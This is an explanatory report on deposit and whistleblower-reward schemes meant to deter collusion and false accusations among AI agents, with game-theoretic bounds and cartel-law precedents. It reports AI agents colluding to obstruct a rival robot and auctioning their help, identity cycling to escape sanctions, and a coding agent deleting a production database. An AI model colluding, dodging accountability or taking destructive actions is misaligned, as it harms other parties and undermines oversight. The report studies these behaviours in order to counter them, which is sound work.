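# Deposits that deter collusion and false reports among AI agents

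## What the deposits are and what problem they address

A deposit scheme requires each AI agent to put up money before it joins a shared system, and the agent loses the money if it misbehaves. The deposits are mainly meant to deter collusion, in which several agents work together at the expense of the rest. The idea draws on building contracts, cartel law and blockchains.

An AI agent is a program that can take actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or driving a motor, as well as answer questions. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a reasoning engine, typically a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, joined to a "harness", the surrounding software that passes on the user's instructions, keeps temporary notes and runs the tools the model calls. An agent is autonomous to the extent that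 it acts without a person approving each step. It usually has an operator, the person or firm that deploys it and owns the money it posts as a deposit.

### How agents collude

*Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that control physical machines. In one experiment, two robot arms and a small robot car were set up around two red blocks. Models that process both images and text ran all three machines and could negotiate in plain language. Each arm's goal was to collect as many blocks as possible, while the car patrolled as a third party. The left arm offered the car a share of its profit to obstruct the right arm. The car then drove into the workspace and stopped between the right arm and its target, and the left arm took both blocks. The car also started an auction in which the arms could bid against each other for its help.

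Nobody had programmed that bargain, but the set-up gave each arm a selfish goal and a fixed prize to compete for. The experiment therefore shows that such models can find a corrupt deal when it benefits them. It gives little evidence of how often they would look for one in ordinary work.

Collusion is coordination in which some agents gain by harming other agents or undermining the system's goal. The harm is part of the definition because shared systems exist so that agents can coordinate. If the two arms had agreed to take one block each and stay out of each other's way, they would have coordinated without colluding.

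The left arm and the car had an explicit agreement, with an offer, terms and an acceptance. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) isolates this kind of agreement. It offers one agent a secret capability, tells the agent that the capability is unfair, and activates it only if a chosen partner separately consents. Agents can also coordinate tacitly, without any such exchange. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Language models may also coordinate through focal points, which are options that stand out to everyone, such as the main station for two people who have lost each other in a strange city. *Tacit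 Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models on tasks of this sort, and Idowu and colleagues expect agents built on the same model to share focal points more readily.

The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion matters for deposits because a report has to disclose something. A party to an explicit bargain can disclose the names, the plan and the time, but a pricing program that has drifted into high prices may have nothing to disclose. Idowu and colleagues call rewards for confession particularly effective against tacit collusion, since each agent must consider that another may report it. But they also ask how an agent with no interpretable representation of collusion could choose to report it. The second point seems stronger. An outsider could still report a suspicious pattern of prices, but these schemes rely mostly on insiders, who need some record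 of a deal before they can report one.

### Two deposits and one full cycle

Collusion and dishonest reporting are separate kinds of misconduct, and each has its own deposit. A system that pays for reports of collusion makes dishonest reporting profitable, including false accusations, which name agents who did not collude. To deter collusion, an agent posts an honesty deposit, D_h, when it joins. It gets the money back if it behaves and forfeits it if someone establishes misconduct. To deter dishonest reporting, an agent posts a reporting deposit, D_r, when it accuses others, and loses it if the accusation fails.

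The reporter, or whistleblower, is the agent that discloses collusion, whether or not it took part. The adjudicator is whoever or whatever decides that misconduct occurred or that a report is true. Slashing means taking all or part of a deposit under a rule fixed in advance, and software usually carries it out. The software is often a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out by fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single one can rewrite it unnoticed. With a smart contract, agents don't have to trust a manager to return their money, but they still have to trust the adjudicator, because the contract acts on whatever verdict it receives.

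In an invented example, five warehouse robots, each with a different operator, pick orders for pay. Every operator posts an honesty deposit of 100, so the contract holds 500. Robots A, B and C then agree that C will block an aisle while A and B take the best-paid orders, and that all three will share the extra income. Before they carry out the plan, C posts a reporting deposit of 100 and gives the adjudicator the details, naming everyone involved, including itself. The adjudicator then watches whether the named robots do what C predicted.

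If they do, the adjudicator accepts the report. A, B and C forfeit 100 each, and the contract pays C the 300 and returns its reporting deposit. Since 100 of the 300 was C's own money, C gains 200. D and E collect their deposits when they leave. If the named robots don't, the adjudicator rejects the report, C loses its 100, and the others keep theirs.

These rules are simplified from those of Liu and colleagues. Their adjudicator is the "system manager", which also registers the agents and is assumed to be honest. It pays the reward from its own funds, then reimburses itself from the forfeited deposits. C has to pay alongside A and B because the colluders could otherwise identify the reporter as the one who went unpunished. A ring signature hides the reporter's identity from the manager too, by proving that a message came from a member of a group without revealing which one.

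Hua and colleagues have built a working system that does part of this. The firm behind an agent makes a checkable promise, for instance that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list, and locks a reserve in a smart contract. A user who detects a breach posts a bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the agent's logs. The contract pays the user and returns the bond if the verifier confirms the breach, and otherwise gives the bond to the firm. Hua and colleagues ran 16 such claims on a live blockchain network. However, their system deals with one agent breaking one formal rule, and the agreement between A, B and C might leave no forbidden action in any of their logs.

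Adjudicators make mistakes, so any calculation about deposits needs error rates as well as sums of money.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D_h | Honesty deposit | Money an agent posts on joining and forfeits for established misconduct |
| D_r | Reporting deposit | Money an agent posts with an accusation and forfeits if the accusation fails |
| p | Detection probability | Chance that an agent that misbehaves loses its deposit |
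| q | Wrongful forfeiture rate | Chance that an honest agent loses its deposit |
| a | True acceptance rate | Chance that the adjudicator accepts a true report |
| ε | False acceptance rate | Chance that the adjudicator accepts a false accusation |

### Why C might report

The case for deposits assumes that agents are rational, meaning they choose whatever brings them the highest expected payoff. For a language model, this is a modelling assumption. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits collusion among such models, explicitly makes a similar assumption that prompts, tools or rewards lead agents to behave as if they were pursuing a collusive objective. Its auditor uses that objective to reason about the agents, though no agent computes it.

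In game theory, a dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the plan would earn each of the three robots an extra 60, again an invented figure. If A and B keep quiet, C makes 60 by keeping quiet and 200 by reporting, so all three keeping quiet is not a Nash equilibrium.

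The argument shows that when no member of a cartel has reported, at least one has a reason to, but it doesn't show that reporting is dominant. If the system pays only for the first valid report, and A has already filed one, C gains nothing by filing a second. Liu and colleagues claim that reporting dominates collusion, but their proof compares the payoffs only where the other members keep colluding, and they adopt a first-report rule. Colluders can try to remove the reason to report with collusion collateral, money they post to one another and lose if they break the agreement.

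### Why the money comes first

A fine imposed afterwards requires somebody to pay it, and people currently have little recourse when an agent causes harm. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. When a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database, the affected user got a public promise of a refund, which depended on the chief executive's goodwill.

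The agent itself may own nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses the argument that sanctions cannot deter an AI without property because it has nothing to lose. The fine then has to come from the operator, and collecting it may be difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the people behind an agent may be dead, hard to find, outside the court's jurisdiction or unable to pay. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could also keep running after its owner dies.

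An agent may no longer exist by the time a fine is imposed. Arbel and colleagues imagine an assistant that offers to speed up a user's slow internet connection. The user accepts, and the assistant calls in many other agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives to ask about unauthorized access to a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents that probed the routers no longer exist because somebody shut them down months earlier.

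An agent may also come back under another name. Leibo and colleagues compare an agent that clones itself and acquires fresh credentials to a "phoenix company", which folds to escape its debts and reopens as a new firm. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer who changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and relaunches it as a new version with a clean record. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (1999) analysed the same problem in online communities where members could discard a bad name for free. They found that much cooperation could survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment from established members. In the published version (2001), they also considered entry fees, which let others trust newcomers but shut out participants who stand to earn little.

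An honesty deposit is like such a fee, except that a well-behaved agent gets it back. An honest operator gives up the use of the money in the meantime and risks losing it wrongly. A dishonest operator can't save the deposit by deleting the agent, because the money is already in the contract when the misconduct comes to light, and each new identity needs a new deposit. A reputation system lacks this protection because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), it depends on persistent identity.

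Deposits make it possible to collect a penalty, but they don't establish which agent misbehaved or whose money is at stake. Liu and colleagues require verifiable identity information at registration and treat every agent as an independent party. If a single operator owned robots A, B and C, C's reward for reporting would come from the operator's own money, so the operator would gain nothing from the report.

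The party that loses the money is also not the program that makes the decision. *The Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes liability that falls on a sponsor, is covered by an insurer, or is met from an agent's own stake, and recommends starting with the sponsor. An operator with money at risk has reason to choose and instruct its agents carefully, but an agent's own choices will change only if its instructions or training make it weigh the loss. Arbel and colleagues think pressure on operators will often not be enough, because operators cannot foresee or watch every decision. They propose a legal entity through which AIs would manage assets they could lose.

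### Other answers to collusion, and where deposits come from

Idowu and colleagues sort human measures against collusion into five groups and look for an AI counterpart to each. Sanctions, such as fines and debarment, become penalties in an agent's reward signal, loss of tools or communication channels, or exclusion from the system. Leniency and whistleblowing become immunity for the first agent to confess and bounties for agents that watch the others. Monitoring and auditing carry over most directly, in the form of logs of messages and actions, overseer programs, and random inspections. Under market design, a platform might make agents bid without seeing each other's bids, restrict free-form messages, or mix models from different makers. Governance covers staged deployment, separation of overseers from operators, and a shutdown switch that humans control.

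Agents with similar training can look coordinated when they are not, so monitoring flags agents that haven't colluded. Limits on communication obstruct honest work as well as collusion.

Deposits are not among the five categories. They would belong to both of the first two, since the honesty deposit makes a sanction collectable and then funds the whistleblower's reward. The reporting deposit addresses false reports that agents file against competitors, a problem that Idowu and colleagues leave largely to better verification.

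Liu and colleagues present their scheme as an alternative to monitoring. They argue that physical systems are too noisy to police from outside. When a gripper misses its block, for example, the agent controlling it may be colluding or may have misjudged the distance. Their description of the scheme as "detection-free" goes too far, because the manager still has to establish whether a report is true. The report does narrow the manager's search to named suspects and a predicted act.

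Each part of the scheme has a different precedent. One precedent for the deposit is the performance bond, which is money, or a guarantor's promise of money, that a client can claim if a builder fails to finish the work. Leibo and colleagues point to an older one, the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner granted to a slave for doing business. The owner's liability was capped at the fund's value. They suggest a digital version for AI agents. The reward for betraying fellow colluders comes from cartel law. When the European Commission fined truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel. Slashing comes from blockchains in which the computers that confirm transactions lock up currency and can lose it for breaking the rules. Liu and colleagues name it as their inspiration.

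Several other designs use some form of deposit, mostly to guard against failures by a single agent. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a service provider posts collateral before its agent receives a client's funds. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could post computing time instead of money. *AgentCity* (2026) comes closer to addressing collusion, with a minimum stake that accounts for the chance that agents form a coalition.

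## How large an honesty deposit must be

An honesty deposit must be large enough to make misconduct unprofitable but small enough that honest operators will still post it. Both limits come from comparing expected payoffs. The simplest case is one agent with one opportunity for misconduct and no rewards for reporting.

### The smallest deposit that deters

Suppose misconduct would earn an agent a gain of g. With a detection probability of p, an agent that misbehaves can expect g − pD_h. With a wrongful forfeiture rate of q, an honest agent can expect −qD_h. Honesty is the better choice when −qD_h is greater than g − pD_h, which rearranges to

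D_h > g / (p − q).

If g = 100, p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the deposit must exceed 100/0.48, or about 208. The warehouse robots in the earlier example each stood to gain 60, so at the same error rates they would need deposits of more than 125. The 100 that each operator posted would have been too little without the reward for reporting.

The deposit works only because p and q differ. Behaving cuts the agent's chance of losing the money from 50% to 2%. If behaving made no difference to that chance, no deposit, however large, would deter the agent from misbehaving.

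This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Later work in this tradition often starts from the harm an act does instead of the offender's gain. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 1998) gives the example of an act that causes $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection. It sets the best fine at $4,000, because the expected fine then equals the harm, and people commit the act only if they gain more than $1,000. A designer who wants to rule out collusion altogether needs to use the colluders' gain, but may find the harm easier to estimate. Harm is a safe substitute as long as it exceeds the gain.

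The condition assumes that operators are risk-neutral, meaning that a 50% chance of losing 208 counts the same as a certain loss of 104. It also assumes that a colluder keeps its gain even if the adjudicator catches it. If the system can take back the gain too, the expected gain from misconduct is only (1 − p)g, and the smallest deposit in the example falls from 208 to 104.

The gain g must include everything the agent can take before it loses the deposit. Suppose a robot can cheat three times before the adjudicator rules on any attempt, gaining 100 each time with an independent 50% chance of detection. It gains 300 and loses its deposit with probability 0.875, so the deposit must exceed about 343.

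An audit doesn't always lead to a penalty, so p is easy to overestimate. Olken's *Corruption Lecture* describes his field experiment on road-building in Indonesian villages, which raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of spending that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly breaches of procedure that weren't solid evidence of theft. Using the audit rate as p would have made the deposit far too low.

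### The largest deposit that honest operators will post

Let s be the surplus an honest operator makes by joining, compared with its best alternative and before counting the cost of the deposit. The deposit has an expected cost of qD_h from wrongful forfeiture. It also ties up money that could have earned a return elsewhere. If that return is r per month and the system holds the money for T months, the cost is rTD_h. An honest operator joins only if s covers both, so

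D_h ≤ s / (q + rT).

Suppose an operator could earn 1% a month on its money and must wait one month to get its deposit back, so rT is 0.01. A deposit of 208 then costs an honest operator about 4.17 in expected wrongful loss and 2.08 in forgone returns. The operator will join only if its surplus is at least about 6.25.

A deposit can satisfy both limits only if s/g is greater than (q + rT)/(p − q). In the example, the surplus from honest work must be more than a sixteenth of the gain from misconduct. The table changes one figure at a time, and its last column assumes a surplus of 20.

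| Change from the base case | Smallest deposit that deters | Surplus needed to post it | Largest deposit if s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 208 | 6.25 | 667 |
| g rises to 200 | 417 | 12.5 | 667 |
| p falls to 0.1 | 1,250 | 37.5 | 667 |
| q rises to 0.1 | 250 | 27.5 | 182 |
| rT rises to 0.05 | 208 | 14.6 | 286 |

With a surplus of 20, no deposit works when p falls to 0.1 or when q rises to 0.1. In either case, a larger surplus would allow some deposit to work again, but the system may have to pay agents more to provide it.

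A deposit that fails these tests can be worse than no deposit, because it can drive out honest operators while dishonest ones stay. If the surplus is only 3, the largest acceptable deposit is 100 and the smallest effective one is still 208. At a deposit of 80, everyone joins and misconduct is profitable. At 150, an honest operator expects to lose 1.5 by joining and stays away, while an operator that plans to cheat expects to make 26.5. At 250, nobody joins.

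### Two kinds of mistake

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) point out that, in the standard economic theory, punishing the innocent weakens deterrence as much as letting off the guilty. The same is true of the deterrence condition here. Raising q by 0.08 and lowering p by 0.08 both increase the smallest deposit in the example from 208 to 250. However, honest operators also have to pay for wrongful forfeitures. The rise in q increases the surplus they need from 6.25 to 27.5, whereas the fall in p increases it only to 7.5. Wrongful forfeitures therefore do more harm than missed colluders to a scheme that depends on honest agents choosing to join.

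Lando (2004) argues in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that the standard theory fails when the authorities punish the wrong person. His example is speeding. If a camera measures speed badly, a driver who keeps to the limit may get a fine anyway, so he has less reason to keep to it. If the police misread number plates, he may get a fine for someone else's speeding, but that can happen however fast he drives, so his reason to slow down is as strong as before.

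Mistaken identity seems likely in collusion cases, since an honest robot may have been in the aisle that others were blocking. If every agent in the base case also has an independent 5% risk of losing its deposit for something another agent did, the smallest deposit rises only from 208 to 219. It rises because an agent can lose its deposit only once, so one that has already lost it by mistake has nothing left at stake. But the surplus an honest operator needs rises from 6.25 to 17.3. Such mistakes barely weaken deterrence among the agents that join, and they keep many honest agents out.

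Mistakes can also make agents too careful. Lando reports earlier findings that when enforcement is uncertain, people who can choose how careful to be are often too careful, like a driver who stays well below the speed limit. An agent with a large deposit at stake might refuse harmless cooperation because it could look like collusion.

### Fewer checks and larger deposits

Checking very rarely and demanding an enormous deposit seems to be a low-cost way to meet the deterrence condition. Becker reached a similar conclusion about fines. Police and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. So if offenders are risk-neutral, society does best to push the chance of conviction towards zero and raise the fine to match. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance.

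The argument is weaker for deposits, because every agent that joins has to lock one up, while only people who are convicted pay a fine. Suppose the system in the base case checks a tenth as often, so that p falls to 0.05 and q to 0.002. The smallest deposit rises from 208 to 2,083. An honest agent's expected wrongful loss is still 4.17, because it faces a tenth of the risk of losing ten times the money. But its forgone returns rise from 2.08 to 20.8, so the surplus it needs rises from 6.25 to 25. The system has to weigh this extra cost to each honest agent against what it saves on checks.

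A deposit also can't exceed what the depositor can raise. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about fines, where the maximum may be everything the offender owns.

### Why employers seldom ask for bonds

Employers could in theory require large deposits from their staff. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) model a worker who posts a bond, can save one unit of effort by shirking, and loses the bond if the firm finds out. They conclude that the firm should spend nothing on monitoring and demand a bond of at least 1/p, which is the deterrence condition with g = 1 and no wrongful forfeitures. Yet real firms rarely require up-front bonds, and they do monitor their workers. In 1983 about 7% of American private-sector workers outside agriculture were supervisors or inspectors, and a later survey put businesses' spending on security at roughly $12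 billion a year.

Dickens and colleagues think workers' lack of cash can't fully explain why few firms require deposits. If it did, firms would take whatever cash workers had, or pay them nothing at first, and few do either.

The use of bonds may also be limited because an employer who holds one has a reason to accuse the worker falsely and keep it. Sending forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve the problem, because the employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions. Dickens and colleagues accept that this limits bonds to some extent but doubt that it is what stops the typical employer from using them. They argue that if it were, large firms with reputations to protect could demand bigger bonds and pay lower wages than small firms. In fact, large firms pay more.

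They give more weight to law and morale. American and English courts refuse to enforce a contract term that takes much more than the breach cost the other party, but a firm that rarely catches cheating needs a penalty that large to deter it. Workers may resent a demand for a bond as a sign of distrust, and managers may be reluctant to impose a punishment that seems disproportionate.

Some of these obstacles look smaller for AI agents. Operators are often firms with money. A smart contract pays out without waiting for a court, although an operator might still sue to recover its deposit. Morale matters less when the worker is a program, but the people who run it may still object to harsh terms.

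False seizure is a more serious problem. If the system's manager keeps the forfeited deposits, the error rate q may rise with the size of the deposit, because a larger deposit is more tempting to take. Operators who suspect this will refuse to post large deposits even if the stated error rate is low. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the manager is honest.

Deposits are common where customers can easily walk away. Dickens and colleagues mention firms that rent out bicycles, cars and video cassettes, which would struggle to turn away a careless customer the next time. An operator that can relaunch its agent under a new name is much like that customer. Some employees who can presumably afford bonds also post them. Xu reports in *CEO Bonding* that around a tenth of Chinese corporations use performance bonds for their chief executives, and that the bonds are sizeable compared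 with the executives' cash pay.

### How long to hold the money

A deposit deters only while the system holds it. If collusion usually takes three months to detect and an agent can withdraw its deposit after one, a colluder can take its gain, collect the deposit and leave. Many systems therefore have a lock-up period, a delay between an agent's request to leave and the return of its money. The delay has to be longer than detection normally takes. The system also has to pause the countdown during an investigation, or an accused agent could wait for the delay to end and withdraw its money.

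A longer lock-up raises p, because more cases are discovered before the deposit is returned, but it also raises rT. The next table uses invented detection rates, a capital cost of 1% a month, and the same g and q as before. For simplicity, T is the whole time the system holds the deposit.

| Months held | p | Smallest deposit that deters | Surplus needed to post it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 556 | 16.7 |
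| 3 | 0.40 | 263 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 208 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 200 | 28.0 |

Of these four options, a three-month hold burdens honest operators least. Returning the money after one month requires a deposit so large that honest operators are no better off than under a six-month hold. Very few new cases appear after six months, so a longer hold mostly adds to the cost.

### Partial forfeiture and topping up

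A rule that takes the whole deposit for any offence gives an agent no reason to prefer a small offence to a large one. Dickens and colleagues repeat the old example that if the penalty for stealing $10 is death, the thief might as well steal $10,000. They suggest firms could take a larger share of the bond for more serious misconduct.

Partial forfeiture makes deposits more expensive, because deterrence depends on the amount an agent would lose, not the amount it posted. If the rule takes 40% of the deposit for the offence in the base case, the agent has to post about 521 to have 208 at risk. An honest operator then needs a surplus of 9.4 instead of 6.25.

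A partial loss also leaves the deposit too small. After losing 40% of 521, the agent has about 312 left and would lose only 125 the next time, which isn't enough to deter a gain of 100. The system therefore has to keep the agent out until its operator tops up the deposit. That is hard on an honest operator that has lost money by mistake and can't quickly find another 208.

### Future earnings in place of part of the deposit

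An agent that expects to earn well in a system has something to lose even without a deposit. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to officials who might take bribes. In Olken's summary of their model, an official earns a wage w, could earn v elsewhere, and has the chance to take a bribe b. With probability p the official loses the bribe and the job and has to settle for v. Honesty is at least as good as corruption if

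w − v ≥ b(1 − p) / p.

To deter a bribe of 100 when the detection rate is 20%, the job has to pay 400 more than the alternative. To avoid overpaying every official, Becker and Stigler proposed selling the job for the same 400. The official pays on entry and earns the money back by staying honest, so the entry price works like a deposit. Olken adds that a state that charges high entry fees has a reason to fire people without cause, a worry that also arises with employee bonds.

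Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, combines deposits and future earnings in a single condition. His model covers networks such as Filecoin, which stores data, and Helium, which provides wireless coverage, where software pays independent owners for supplying the hardware. In each period, a provider learns its own circumstances, such as the level of demand, and decides whether to do the job properly. It then passes or fails an audit. A provider that fails loses a fixed share of its deposit and goes on probation at lower pay. It must restore its deposit before working again, and returns to good standing after passing a set number of audits.

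Qazi calculates g/(p − q) for every profitable kind of misconduct in every set of circumstances, and calls the largest value the deterrence ratio, Γ. He proves that providers always comply if and only if

money forfeited + present value of future earnings lost ≥ Γ.

In the earlier example, Γ is about 208. If a failed audit would cost the agent future earnings worth 108 today, a deposit of just over 100 is enough. The calculation uses the largest temptation because a deposit sized to the average would fail whenever the temptation is above average.

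The proof depends on four conditions. First, every profitable kind of misconduct must be more likely to result in a fail than honest work is, even when the provider does its best to fool the auditors. No scheme based on passes and fails can deter a kind of misconduct that doesn't meet this condition. Second, the auditors must report truthfully. Third, honest work must be no more likely to fail than any costlier way of working, which rules out the overcautious behaviour that Lando describes. Fourth, honest providers must still find it worthwhile to stay when they are on probation.

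Qazi's numerical example has a deterrence ratio of 20 but caps the deposit at 10, so future earnings have to supply the rest of the deterrence. Probation pay must be at least 13.5, which covers running costs of 10, the 2 the provider could earn elsewhere, and 1.5 for the cost of the deposit. Pay in good standing must then be about 10.5 higher, at roughly 24. Without the cap, a deposit of 20 would deter cheating by itself, and by Qazi's formulas average pay could fall from 23.5 to 15. On these figures, deposits are a much cheaper deterrent than high pay, and future earnings are useful mainly when providers can't post a large enough deposit.

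Qazi finds that a single probation step, with full pay after one passed audit, is at least as good as any longer probation. A provider starting a long probation gains little by passing one audit, because its pay stays low for many more, and it loses little by failing. With the discount and error rates from Qazi's example, extending a flat-pay probation from one audit to five weakens the deterrent effect of future pay by about a third.

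The prospect of losing future earnings does not deter an operator that plans to shut its agent down next week, or one that can bring it back under a new identity. Qazi therefore requires that leaving and re-entering cost at least as much as escaping probation is worth. The cost includes the price of a new identity, the forfeited money, and what the provider could have earned elsewhere during the lock-up. Lock-up has no other role in his model. Each period's audit produces its result at once, so the model cannot be used to determine how long a system should wait for slow evidence. Qazi also assumes that a provider can restore its deposit immediately, without running short of cash.

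The model considers each provider's choice separately and doesn't cover agreements between providers. Its most relevant part for collusion is the gap between p and q. Where providers prove their work cryptographically, as in data storage, Qazi expects the gap to be wide and modest deposits to be enough. Where auditors can only sample the output, as in networks that sell AI computation, a good enough imitation can shrink the gap towards zero. The deposit would then have to be impossibly large, so he recommends improving verification first. Collusion between agents that negotiate in ordinary language is probably a difficult case too, because an outside auditor may be unable to distinguish it from what honest agents do.

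## Paying reporters out of the colluders' deposits

Colluders know what they agreed to, even when outside auditors can't recognize the collusion. If the system offers the forfeited deposits to whichever colluder reveals the agreement first, the same money penalizes collusion and pays for detecting it.

### The deposit that makes reporting pay

In the warehouse example, robot C was one of three colluders and gained two deposits by reporting. Under the rule of Liu and colleagues, a reporter among n colluders nets (n − 1)D_h. The forfeited deposits cover the whole reward but leave nothing to compensate the agents that lost work to the colluders.

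A colluder will report only if the reward at least equals the profit from keeping quiet. Liu and colleagues calculate that profit for agents that divide paid tasks among themselves. The last column of the table gives invented values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents in the system | 10 |
| M | Tasks they divide | 100 |
| c | Cost of doing one task | 6 |
| u | Profit on one task (pay minus cost) | 10 − 6 = 4 |
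| n | Number of colluders | 2 to 5 |
| S | Extra tasks each colluder obtains | varies |
| k | Tasks each colluder takes the pay for but skips | varies |

An honest agent does M/N tasks and earns (M/N)u, which is 40 in the example. A colluder obtains M/N + S tasks. It makes u on each of them and saves a further c on each one it skips, so its profit is (M/N + S)u + kc. The reward is at least that large if

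D_h ≥ [(M/N + S)u + kc] / (n − 1).

In the worst case the colluders take all M tasks and each of them gets M/n. The next table shows the deposit this requires.

| Colluders | Tasks each | Deposit if they do all the work | Deposit if they skip all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 67 | 167 |
| 4 | 25 | 33 | 83 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

A pair is the hardest colluding group to break up. Each member gets half of the gains from colluding, and a member who reports the other collects only one deposit. In a larger group, each member has a smaller share to lose, and a reporter collects more deposits. The system's designers can't know in advance how many agents will collude, so they have to make deposits large enough to break up a pair.

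### Checking the published bound

For the worst case, Liu and colleagues require a deposit of at least M/2 times a per-task amount, but they don't define the symbol for that amount. If it means the profit on a task, the bound in the example is 50 × 4 = 200. That is right for two colluders who do all the work, but it leaves out kc, the saving from skipped work. Two colluders who skip all the work would each make 500 by keeping quiet and only 200 by reporting. If the symbol means the full pay for a task, the bound is 50 × 10 = 500, which also covers this case, so a designer should use the full pay.

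That figure is slightly too high, because the comparison includes the colluder's ordinary income but leaves out the reporter's. If the reporter goes back to honest work and earns its usual 40, a deposit of 460 is enough.

More seriously, the bound grows with the size of the system. Even on the lower reading, (M/2)u is N/2 times an honest agent's whole profit. With ten agents, the deposit is five times that profit. With 100 agents that still have ten tasks each, it is fifty times that profit, or 2,000.

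Honest operators would refuse to post that much. At the error rate and capital cost used earlier (q = 0.02 and rT = 0.01), an operator with a surplus of 40 will post at most 1,333. Under the lower reading, the required deposit exceeds that limit once the system has more than 66 agents, and under the higher reading, once it has 27.

The growth comes from assuming that two agents could take every task in the system. Capping the number of tasks each agent can hold would prevent this growth. If the cap were 20 tasks at once, two colluders who skipped all their work would make at most 200 each, so a deposit of 200 would be enough for a system of any size.

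### Whether reporting is dominant

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues states that once the deposit meets their bound, reporting strictly dominates colluding, and collusion cannot last in the only equilibrium. In the proof, each member either colludes or reports. The proof sets the payoff from reporting at (n − 1)D_h, shows that this is larger than the profit from collusion, and concludes that every member reports.

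But if every member reports, they can't all receive that payoff, because the manager rewards only the earliest report it verifies. The table corrects for this in an example where two colluders plan to skip all their work and the deposit is 600. It assumes that when both report, each is equally likely to be first and the slower one gets its reporting deposit back. It also includes the option of refusing to join, which the proof leaves out.

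| | Partner keeps quiet | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Join and keep quiet | 500 | −600 |
| Join and report | 600 | 0 on average |
| Refuse to join | 40 | 40 |

In both columns, an agent that has already joined does better by reporting than by staying silent, so the theorem's conclusion holds here even though the proof doesn't establish it. As in the warehouse example, the conclusion fails if the agent knows that its partner has already filed a report.

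The last row matters more for deterrence. An agent that expects its partner to report will refuse to join, as the designer wants, because refusing earns 40 and joining earns an average of zero. But an agent that expects its partner to keep quiet does best by joining and then reporting, which earns 15 times as much as honest work.

The theorem also treats collusion as a single event. If the 100 tasks are one round of many, a reporter gives up the profit from colluding in later rounds. With an 85% chance of another round each time, two colluders who trust each other would earn about 3,333 each on average. A reporter would earn its reward plus an average of about 227 from honest work in later rounds. The deposit would have to be about 3,100 to make reporting the better choice, so M must include every task the colluders could expect to share.

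### Rewards in cartel law

Competition authorities have more experience with this problem. In 1978 the US Department of Justice introduced a leniency programme that gave officials a lot of discretion, and very few firms applied. In 1993 it made amnesty automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation. Spagnolo reports in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that applications then rose more than tenfold. A smart contract would make the payment even more predictable, although the manager would still decide whether to accept a report.

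The rise in applications doesn't prove that fewer cartels formed. Spagnolo points out that a programme that deterred every cartel would leave none to detect. Likewise, deposits that deterred all collusion would leave none to report, so a large number of paid reports would be weak evidence that the deposits work.

Spagnolo explains why smaller fines can deter collusion when cartel members are rewarded for reporting it. A cartel works only if its members expect to profit from joining and expect to gain more by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Ordinary fines deter collusion by making it unprofitable to join, so they have to outweigh the whole profit from collusion after allowing for the low chance of detection. Rewards only have to make betraying the other members more profitable than keeping the agreement. Spagnolo and Buccirossi estimate that, when rewards are available, the smallest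 effective fine is less than a tenth of earlier estimates.

In Becker's theory, even an infinite fine deters nobody if the authorities never catch anyone. Spagnolo argues in *Divide et Impera* that finite fines can deter cartels completely, without any inspections, if the first member to report receives the fines that all the others pay. Liu and colleagues use essentially the same rule with deposits instead of fines.

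The design pays only the first reporter, which sets each member's interest against the group's as sharply as possible and gives each a reason to report quickly. Spagnolo cites several models that support this restriction, and one experiment in which it didn't change how often people reported. All the subjects in that experiment had to collude, so it couldn't measure whether the rule stops cartels from forming.

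A milder scheme would return only the reporter's own deposit. In the example, reporting would then be worth zero instead of 600, and two colluders who trusted each other would keep quiet. The early paper *Optimal Leniency Programs* concluded that this kind of leniency could not affect organized crime. Spagnolo later found that it might, partly because each member has to worry that another will report first.

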